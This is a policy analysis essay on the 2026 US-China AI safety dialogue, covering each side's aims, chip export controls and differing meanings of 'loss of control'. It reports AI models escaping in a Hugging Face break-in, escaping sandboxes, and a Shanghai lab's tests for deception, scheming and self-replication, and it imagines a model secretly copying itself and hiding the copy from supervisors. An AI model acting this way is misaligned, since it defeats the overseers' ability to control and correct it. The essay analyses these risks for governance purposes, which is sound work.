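On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) (Associated Press, in Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). By the end of the next day, the White House had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) thought the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

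The administration's statements are nearly consistent if Washington treats the speed of AI development and the handling of accidents as separate matters. On this reading, the most charitable one that takes all the statements seriously, the administration refuses any limit on how fast American companies build models or how capable those models become, but it will cooperate on measures that don't slow them down. A warning about an escaped model would not delay the next model, and neither would an agreement to keep such models from terrorists. The lead matters because the country in front can describe its tests, or admit to an accident, with less fear that its rival will overtake it. Trump's refusal to "integrate" with China, on the ground that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", would then be about joint development, which the September announcements did not call for.

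Bessent's stated aim is hard to reconcile with Trump's position. Four days before the New York meeting, Bessent said he hoped to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems". He didn't explain the phrase, but it probably refers to a world split between American and Chinese technology with separate standards. Avoiding that split would require much of the openness that Trump rejected ten days later.

It is also unclear what Trump wanted to leave "exactly where it is", because his government was already regulating AI. His order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" for new models. The administration has not published the framework's terms, and the Center for American Progress describes it as a secret licensing system in all but name. In October, Bessent responded to companies worried about their own models by saying "They should slow down", and compared their appeals for regulation to the fictional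 murderer Hannibal Lecter asking to be stopped. If a slowdown would lose the race to China, it would do so whether a government or the companies decided on it.

Even on the charitable reading, the talks can achieve only so much. If American and Chinese specialists compared their tests and found the next generation of models too dangerous to release, the obvious response would be for both countries to hold those models back, but the administration has already ruled that out. Bessent left slightly more room in his November speech. He said that as the technology advances, so will "the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to The Straits Times, though he did not name any.

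### What the AI companies asked for

The companies that build frontier models had asked the government for more than talks. On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

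The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world slow AI development if it had to. They did not ask for a pause. They were particularly worried about automated AI research, in which models design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan explains that companies would take such a request to a government because none of them can slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, and they want a neutral party to confirm that the others are slowing too.

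In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic anyway, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also cut back his company's development that month. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. Trump and Xi agreed to set up something similar, although the administration doesn't appear to have credited OpenAI with the idea.

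Critics see self-interest in the rules these companies favour. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded firms could easily meet requirements for extensive testing, verification and coordinated pacing. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, whose weights they keep private. Strict rules could therefore protect them from cheaper open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. The industry is divided roughly between sellers of closed models and supporters of open ones. Days before the pacing letter, Nvidia and Microsoft led another open letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed it after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2026).

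Anthropic had also wanted to hold China back long before Mythos. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, later joined the company and testified to the Senate on its behalf in December 2025. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

The criticism is partly fair, but it explains what the companies want better than why the talks are happening. A firm that slows development while its competitors carry on gives up something real, so the September slowdowns are some evidence that the worry is sincere. The administration also did not give the companies what would have helped them most against open-weight rivals. It refused to discuss pacing and exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework. Its relations with Anthropic had also been poor for much of the year.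 The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat, using a power it usually keeps for hostile countries, and a court blocked the resulting ban on government use, the Miami Herald reported. Bessent helped to repair the relationship.

### Congress, secrets and leaks

Senators did not split along party lines when Semafor asked them about the dialogue in May. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it, saying the two leading countries needed "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was wary of it because of the risk of intellectual property theft. By September some members of Congress were demanding hearings on the Hugging Face break-in, and Congress was pressing the administration to publish its framework for new models.

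Blumenthal's fear is the reverse of a common argument for the talks, made by some of the former officials mentioned earlier, that Washington would learn what China can do. Both depend on how much information the two sides would actually exchange.

If the right people attended, official talks could help the United States learn what Chinese companies have not released, how Chinese agencies test models and which results would lead those agencies to stop one. American specialists know much more about the models China has released, because they can download and test those with open weights, and Chinese laboratories often publish detailed technical reports. The New York conversation, which economic officials fitted into a round of trade talks, probably revealed little to either side.

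Worries about Chinese espionage have some basis. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) recounts that after the Beijing summit in May, the United States told its whole delegation to throw away anything they had received or bought in China, probably for fear of spying. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. But calling off the talks would not stop distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers.

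The risk of leaking sensitive information depends on the subject. A government warning the other of an incident need only say what happened and that it was not deliberate. A rival could learn how to find a new kind of software flaw from a detailed account of how a model did it, so officials would have good reason to withhold that account. The risk of sharing research on alignment, and on controlling models when alignment fails, is somewhere in between. The Center for American Progress argues that this research gives no lasting advantage and that both countries should publish it. It would consider having some American work published even if China kept its own secret, because Chinese developers might use it to make their open-weight models safer.

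Some Americans support deliberately sharing more with China. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, thinks an honest account of what American laboratories are seeing would be "a huge way to influence China". The think tank suggests starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and letting the Chinese side ask questions. Neither government has reported holding such a briefing.

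### What Washington has done since May

The strongest evidence that the administration cares about risk is that it has held back American models. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found worrying capabilities. This slowed an American company without giving the US any advantage over China. The proposal for an incident channel is also consistent with concern about risk, because the known escapes that prompted it happened at American companies, and Washington might well have to make the first embarrassing report.

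Other actions make sense mainly as ways to protect the lead. After Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distillation. The administration issued a formal warning in September and tightened access to chips in November, days before the Shenzhen summit.

Several steps served both aims. When the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company suspended both models for several weeks, which kept them from both criminals and Chinese laboratories. The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May would also have served both aims. A rule against letting dangerous models reach criminals would restrict open-weight models most, because nobody can recall them after release, and China publishes most of the leading ones.

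The exemption for Chinese open-weight models is hard to explain by fear of AI or fear of China, since criminals can download the models and Chinese companies use them to compete. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly considered acting against them but met heavy resistance from American technology companies. The reported clearance of H200 chip sales in May is just as hard to explain by either fear. Commercial interests probably account for both decisions.

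So far, Washington has made real sacrifices to reduce AI risks only in its dealings with American companies. In the talks with China, it has offered to give warnings and compare tests, but has refused to discuss the speed of development.

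## What does Beijing want from the talks?

China's account of the Shenzhen summit had one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He had said nearly the same in July, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chinese leaders have asked for "controllable" technology for years, so the line could be a stock phrase. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of responses by specialists, that Xi also spoke in July of "loss of control", his first known use of the term for AI in particular.

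Beijing has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can stop, but it also wants things from Washington that have little to do with safety. Chinese officials often raise both subjects in the same speech or article.

### How seriously China's leaders take the danger

Two years before the Shanghai speech, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to competition and technical progress (Sheehan, 2024). Safety has risen further since. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, recalls that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a catch-all phrase. In July Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials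 could treat the dangers of the most capable models as distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that hopes to lead also has to show other countries that it shares their worries.

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the bluntest warning, in an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.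 *Qiushi*'s website published the passage again on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

But the warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan advises governments to begin with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these would do much about a model that escapes its developers. Qing Yuan does not call for slower development either. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

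China's AI policy has changed more slowly than its official language about AI risk. In his July speech Xi called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks, and emergency procedures. In November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China had expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. That would be a considerable change, because China now regulates the uses of AI closely but, in Lu's words, "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which applications are built. The promise to legislate faster will be hard to assess until a draft specifies which models developers must test and which results would stop a release.

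Chinese scientists have already built some of the tests such a law would need. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of Chinese and American models in seven areas of extreme risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people
- deception and scheming
- AI research that escapes human supervision
- self-replication
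- collusion between AI systems

Under the researchers' two thresholds, a model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further. They found no model over a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most were there for biological and chemical risks too. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. No model reached it for cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research.

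According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. The finding on cyberattacks is out of date because the laboratory published it before Mythos and the break-ins of 2026. More important here, a state-backed institute chose to look for scheming and self-replication, the dangers that Chinese officials mention least.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar mixture in CnAISDA, the AI safety body that Beijing presents as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It called the body's creation a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy advisers who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It proposed two criteria for judging the body's influence at home: how far top leaders took up the subject, and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi's speech a year later meets the first criterion.

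Other senior figures have been less receptive. In September the foreign ministry spoke of "fear-mongering", although the state-run Global Times had relayed the American warnings to Chinese readers in a report that Cowhig (2026) translated. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and thought Chinese developers might need to speed up.

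Sheehan told Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans in the field have always judged events by whether they bring artificial general intelligence closer, so each accident confirms what they already believed. China's leaders, he said, look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If Sheehan is right, China's leaders may be harder to alarm with arguments, but an accident could well alarm them.

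### Why the Party would fear an American model

The July break-in at Hugging Face was such an accident. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Zhong Yan, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website, compared the escaped models to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong quoted experts on both sides of the debate and concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real danger. Zhong then blamed the United States, arguing that it lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and that the accident showed where this could lead.

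That argument is convenient for Beijing, but the fear behind it may be sincere. The Party's main aim is to stay in power, and it suppresses any organised challenge. *Shooting the Suns*, an essay by Nicholas Bequelin in The Ideas Letter, traces China's approach to technology partly to an authoritarian state's need to control a vast and rapidly modernising society. An AI system that shut down payments or electricity across several provinces would threaten that control even if no one intended it. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, because the Party believes it has Chinese labs under control.

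Some official statements fit this reading. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. In the same period, China's internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them.

Chen's priorities still differ from those of the American researchers who warn of extinction. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes an essay he published on 13 September, a week before the New York talks. His first concern was social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage, followed by cyberattacks that harvest personal data. He did not mention human extinction. People who advise the government also worry about jobs. Sheehan's *China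 is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes exercises in which influential members of China's AI policy community ranked seven risks by how much each concerned them. Employment came sixth in early 2024 and near the top two years later. Sheehan considers the exercises closer to focus groups than to surveys, so the rankings are only suggestive.

Washington and Beijing could work together against attacks on infrastructure without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. A Chinese official concerned mainly with public order and an American official concerned mainly with losing control of AI would both want to know within hours if a model had escaped. Since the known escapes involved American models, Beijing would for now receive more of these warnings than it gave.

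However, Beijing may be too confident about its own companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, leaving the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and expecting to build on their solutions. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A company that automates its own research but relies on others for safety methods could run into a new problem before anyone has solved it.

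### Chips, rank and open weights

In Geneva, the Chinese diplomats asked for relief from export controls, and Beijing still wants it. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of imposing round after round of unilateral controls, and says these have damaged trust so badly that joint risk assessment and limits on military AI can hardly advance. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers at a Shanghai university similarly call chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. An American official could fairly object that chip sales show whether Washington wants to trade, not whether either government wants safer AI.

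Beijing also wants more on chips than permission to buy them. The American rules of January 2026 give the US government part of the revenue from approved sales and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers write that this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Accepting the terms could also look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. When the researchers wrote in late May, Nvidia had delivered none of the H200 chips that the US government had reportedly cleared. A concession on chips might therefore earn less goodwill than its American supporters expect, unless it also changed who sets the conditions.

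China's second aim is recognition as an equal. In May Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The Fudan researchers read his remarks as the first public American acknowledgement that China is a peer competitor "capable of standing on equal footing". That is a generous reading, since Bessent also said the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Still, a Chinese audience could see the meeting the same way. Washington gives up little by granting this recognition, and Beijing gets most of it as soon as the talks begin, whatever the delegates discuss.

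The third aim is to protect open-weight models, which is harder to reconcile with safety. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in July, despite speculation that companies would soon have to stop publishing their best models because of the cost and the danger. Schaefer sees a rare opportunity for China to make the world dependent on its technology while few cheap, open American models exist. In an article published during Xi's visit to Washington, Zhou Li wrote that the newest models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are attractive because they are free to download and cost a fraction as much to run as comparable closed American models.

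Zhou also reports, as an achievement, that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software flaws. One such test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can carry out a whole attack as well as Mythos 5 can. But the score helps explain why the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May would be awkward for Beijing, because it would have to restrict a model it is proud of.

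### The broadcaster's two conditions

Around the beginning of September, before the New York meeting, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for the talks. The post attacked Anthropic and laid down two principles, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation.

The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this the natural starting point for any serious discussion, and in principle many American experts want the same distinction. But the two governments would draw the line in different places. Washington defends its chip controls by pointing to military uses, so it would count them as a security matter, while Beijing would count them as competition. If an open-weight model were good at hacking, Washington would again cite security,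 and Beijing could reply that the Americans only want to remove a cheaper rival.

Testing could settle some of these cases. Chinese commentators have also proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. If specialists from both countries agreed on a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network, the result would not depend on who made the model. The two countries would not have to agree about chips first. The Center for American Progress says Washington should consult its allies before accepting any such arrangement.

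The second condition was that the United States first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". CCTV suggested that Washington should investigate companies like Anthropic before asking China to restrict releases and disclose risks. It wanted these companies to publish the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms" (probably the systems that detect who is using a model) and to submit those mechanisms to outside audits.

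The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of this condition, but that is too generous. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, though it is unclear whether any federal agency is. The federal government has restricted American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones, but its framework is secret, so nobody in Beijing can check what it demands of American companies. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but not until January 2028. Washington could meet much of the condition by publishing the federal framework.

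The condition is also one-sided. Chinese companies would not have to do anything until Beijing was satisfied with the American ones, and Beijing could always ask for more. But Beijing did not wait to be satisfied, and neither government's September announcement mentioned the audits or the distinction between threats and competition. The conditions look more like an opening position than like requirements for talks.

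### Is safety a pretext for containment?

Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. This suspicion is common well beyond the government. In September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his argument that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu also expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year, and says he keeps working only because other companies would build the models anyway.

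Such people can cite plenty of American actions and statements. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a report on global AI leadership that urged Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls. Chinese readers could see that the company that warned most loudly about dangerous AI was also asking its government to slow China down. After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. A congressional committee had also advanced a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's.

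But Washington's safety measures restricted American releases and exempted Chinese open-weight models. If safety were only a pretext for containing China, the measures would presumably have targeted Chinese models instead. OpenAI also publicly admitted that its own models had caused the Hugging Face break-in, which does little to help a campaign to portray Chinese AI as the dangerous kind.

The suspicion therefore seems right about American policy on chips and mostly wrong about American safety measures. Washington openly tries to keep China behind, and has little need to use AI accidents as an excuse. Someone can also sincerely believe that advanced AI is dangerous and want the US to stay ahead. If they trust an American company more than a Chinese one to handle AI carefully, they will want a lead large enough to allow for caution. This is roughly Anthropic's position, but to Beijing it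 looks almost the same as containment because it leads to the same policy.

The two governments can weaken the suspicion only with proposals that would make sense even if China were ahead, such as a duty to report escaped models. Proposals to make only the trailing country pause, or to ban open-weight models but not closed ones, don't meet that standard.

### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

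Even honest negotiators could misunderstand each other over the talks' main term, 失控 ("loss of control"). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so any situation that falls short of "control" counts as a loss of it. Its meaning therefore depends on what the speaker thinks control is.

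According to Arcesati, "control" can mean the Party's political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology that foreigners cannot switch off. The day before Xi's July speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that used the term more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power in a society full of AI. The state newspaper People's Daily took up the same theme that month in an interview with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. The headline was a question about what people should do about AI's challenge to "human agency". On this view, people could lose control gradually by handing over their decisions, even if no model disobeyed an instruction.

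American safety researchers usually mean something narrower, a system that pursues its own goals and resists correction. Xi may have touched on this too when he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones in his speech. Arcesati thinks "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models, but she isn't sure that China's leaders worry about alignment the way foreign specialists do.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also points out that China has many definitions of loss of control. Drawing on her observation, the Center for American Progress warns that a government that doesn't want an agreement can always find a reason to reject a definition. Qian's work on artificial general intelligence suggests a deeper difference between the two countries. In an essay that Thompson quotes, she writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots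 and experience of the physical world, while many Americans expect a sudden leap as software improves itself. She thinks each country bases its expectations on what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. Officials who expect slow progress will want standards for robots and their makers, and may see little need for a hotline that is answered within the hour.

Two hypothetical incidents show how these differences could matter. If users tricked a popular Chinese chatbot into spreading a false rumour about a bank failure, and crowds gathered outside branches in several cities, many Chinese officials would call that a loss of control. An American specialist would call it misuse, since the chatbot did what its users asked. Now suppose that a model at a Californian company copies itself to another of the company's servers and hides the copy from its supervisors,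 who find and delete it the same afternoon. The specialist would call that a serious loss of control, while a Chinese official might see a minor technical fault that harmed nobody.

Both governments could sign a promise to keep AI under human control and to warn each other when they fail. After these two incidents, each might sincerely believe that it had nothing to report and that the other had broken its word. The statements after Shenzhen are already vague enough to allow this. jacquesthibs records Trump saying on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", while Xi's published sentence could cover any of the meanings above. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University described an earlier case of apparent agreement in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a Shanghai audience that machines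 might soon threaten human survival, scientists and policymakers from many countries "nodded gravely". Dong thought their apparent consensus concealed a "profound paradox".

Negotiators could avoid much of this by replacing the phrase with a list of behaviours, such as a model leaving its test environment, copying itself without permission or disabling monitoring. People on the Chinese side wanted the November round to produce a classification of risks, which would have done something similar, so at least some of them evidently saw the problem.

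### Telling conviction from messaging

Speeches alone cannot show whether Beijing means what it says, because a leader who only wanted to look responsible would give much the same speech as one who feared AI. Considering the audience helps somewhat. In Shanghai, Xi was addressing foreign governments as well as his own officials. In January, according to Arcesati, he had raised similar worries about new technologies in general at a Politburo study session, where he had less reason to impress foreigners. The state published only a summary of that session, so his remarks there are modest evidence, but they are stronger evidence than another line in a summit readout.

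Outsiders can learn even less from silence. Chinese researchers and workers have had nothing like the public arguments over AI in the United States. Wang (2026) attributes the quiet to "control, not consent", so the lack of argument does not show that people in China are unworried. For the same reason, if state media suddenly began voicing concern, they might be following official instructions.

New regulation would be ambiguous evidence too. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a pattern in which Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. Chinese companies have been catching up, so stricter rules would be likely even if China's leaders were not worried about an intelligence explosion. Their content would be more informative. Rules about political content and user registration would fit the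 usual pattern, but a duty to test models for deception or self-replication, with the power to stop a release, would be hard to explain unless Beijing had some fear of the models themselves.

Limits on open-weight models could also have more than one motive. In July there were reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, and Arcesati could not tell whether the aim was alignment or keeping know-how at home. A rule that stopped foreigners from downloading a model but let Chinese companies keep using it would suggest the aim was to protect know-how. If regulators withheld a model from everyone because it had failed a safety test, they would be giving up sales and influence to reduce a danger. Beijing does not appear to have announced such a case.

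A warning from Beijing about an accident at a Chinese laboratory would be the clearest sign that it wants substantive talks. The warning would embarrass a national champion and weaken the argument that loss of control results from American recklessness. It would also give Washington information that it could not easily get by downloading a Chinese model.

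## Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

A government can report a laboratory accident without settling who may buy which chips, but Chinese officials raise the two subjects together. On 20 October 2026, China's commerce ministry urged the United States in a single sentence to revoke its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

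Some Americans would loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. Others think the US can get worthwhile promises only by tightening the controls.

### What the controls hold back

Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, and need more of them to serve users. The best chips are American designs, so Washington can slow Chinese developers by refusing to license sales. It has much less control over research ideas, which spread through published papers.

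The Commerce Department has expanded the controls unevenly since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025, Biden's officials issued worldwide licensing rules that would also have covered the weights of some AI models. Trump's officials declined to enforce the rules and formally withdrew most of them in November 2026. Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

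The most quoted figures on what this means for China come from Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden. Shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese AI was eight months behind American AI and that he expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms that year.

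Eight months is longer than the three to six months Bessent estimated in April. Such estimates normally measure how long a Chinese model takes to match what an American one could already do, so they depend on which abilities are tested and which models are included. American companies have withheld some of their strongest models from the public, and a comparison of released models would miss that part of their lead.

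The 2 percent figure covers only what China makes, and Chinese companies can use much more. McGuire notes that they also buy American chips legally, smuggle them through third countries, and rent time on them in foreign data centres. He is arguing for tighter controls, which is a reason to treat his numbers with some caution, but few people dispute that American firms have far more computing power.

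### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire supports talks with China about AI safety but expects little from them for now. His argument runs as follows.

1. Both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, so in the long run they will have to cooperate.
2. Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about that kind of misuse, and it sees safety talks as a way to gain access to American technology.
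3. While it believes it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that gets in the way. If it did accept one, nobody could verify the agreement, and China would probably break it.
4. Much tighter export controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.
5. Facing a lead that large and still growing, Beijing would see American AI as a grave threat. It would want an agreement that restrained American models even modestly, and it would comply because it feared that Washington would detect cheating and retaliate.

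He concludes that Washington should close every loophole in the controls and limit the dialogue to safety, excluding chips. He thinks it would be reckless either to ease the controls and hope that China behaves well, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

He cites the Chinese complaints in Geneva as evidence of Beijing's motives. He adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

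### Does each step hold?

The commerce ministry's October statement supports McGuire's reading of Beijing, but other evidence has appeared since Geneva. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested models for extreme risks. People on the Chinese side had also prepared detailed questions for November about which incidents each government should report, and the answers would not get China any chips. Beijing seems to want both technology and protection from accidents, and McGuire gives too little weight to the second.

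He is probably right that Beijing would refuse a limit that kept it in second place, but a bigger gap would not obviously change its mind. If Chinese strategists believe that strong powers use agreements to lock in their advantages, a two-year American lead would make them more suspicious of any agreement.

The history McGuire cites also points away from his conclusion. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the missile crisis of 1962, and that within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. They changed their minds because the crisis frightened them both, and the United States did not have to widen its lead first. They agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire can fairly reply that nobody should wait for a disaster, but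 the precedent doesn't show that pressure can produce an agreement without one.

He doesn't explain how he arrived at a lead of 18 or 24 months. The estimate rests on his view that computing power matters more than anything else in AI development. But if China makes so few chips, its companies could hardly have stayed within eight months of the Americans on domestic chips alone. Closing the loopholes would hurt them badly if they rely heavily on American chips, but less than he expects if they have learned to do more with less, and both are probably true to some degree.

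Even if pressure never produced an agreement, a longer lead could make people safer by giving them more time to prepare. Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos in April 2026. If Chinese companies were eight months behind, they would reach the same level around December 2026, and they might publish the weights. If they were 24 months behind, they would get there in April 2028, and banks and hospitals would have 16 more months to repair their software. This is the best argument for the controls, and it doesn't depend on what Beijing thinks of them, but it also gives Washington a reason never to trade them away.

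### Would a stronger America accept limits?

McGuire explains why a weaker China would want to restrain American models. He doesn't explain why Washington would accept such limits, and he concedes that China would have "little leverage" in such a negotiation. Trump has already refused to slow American companies, which he said lead by a lot.

Anthropic argued in a policy memo that a narrow US lead over China in AI is itself dangerous, according to Domino Theory, a news site that covered the debate after the Beijing summit. If Chinese models catch up, the company argued, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and check them less, and both governments may put off regulation for fear of falling behind. With a comfortable lead, Washington could more easily make its own companies be careful. McGuire similarly told Politico that a bigger lead would let the United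 States write the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

That could happen, but it would be American regulation followed by American pressure rather than an agreement in which both sides give something up. It would also require Washington to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Bessent treats the lead as leverage that the United States must not lose, and a government that thinks this way may be no more willing to slow down with a 24-month lead than with an eight-month one.

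Pressure may also make Beijing more suspicious that safety is a cover for containment. The consultant Paul Triolo raised this objection to Anthropic's memo, writing that a strategy that attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". McGuire could answer that Beijing was already suspicious and keeps coming to meetings anyway. But attending a summit requires much less trust in Washington than the exchanges that would reduce risk the most, such as Chinese engineers telling American officials which dangerous tests their models had failed.

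### Trading chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in return for an AI safety pact. In an interview cited by Domino Theory, he called the controls "an act of aggression" and pointed out that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. For that reason, he said, Americans should not treat them as non-negotiable.

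Mallaby's proposal at least gives Beijing a reason to accept a limit that disadvantages it, whereas McGuire's relies on fear. It also matches what Beijing asks for. But if the controls have achieved as little as Mallaby believes, offering to lift them would win few concessions. If they have slowed China considerably, lifting them would be a valuable offer but would also help Chinese companies build the models that worry Washington.

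The trade would also be hard to enforce, because Chinese companies would keep their chips even if Beijing later broke its promises. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing chips in instalments, each after China had taken a visible step, such as withholding a model that failed an agreed test. Even then, offering chips for such steps could encourage Beijing to hold back measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection.

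American politics also makes the offer difficult. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, track chips after sale, and compel allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If Congress gained a say over licences, Trump could not promise chips on his own authority.

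### Singer's narrower agenda

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, thinks Washington should turn down any "chips for safety" offer in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Up to this point he agrees with McGuire, and both want the talks confined to safety.

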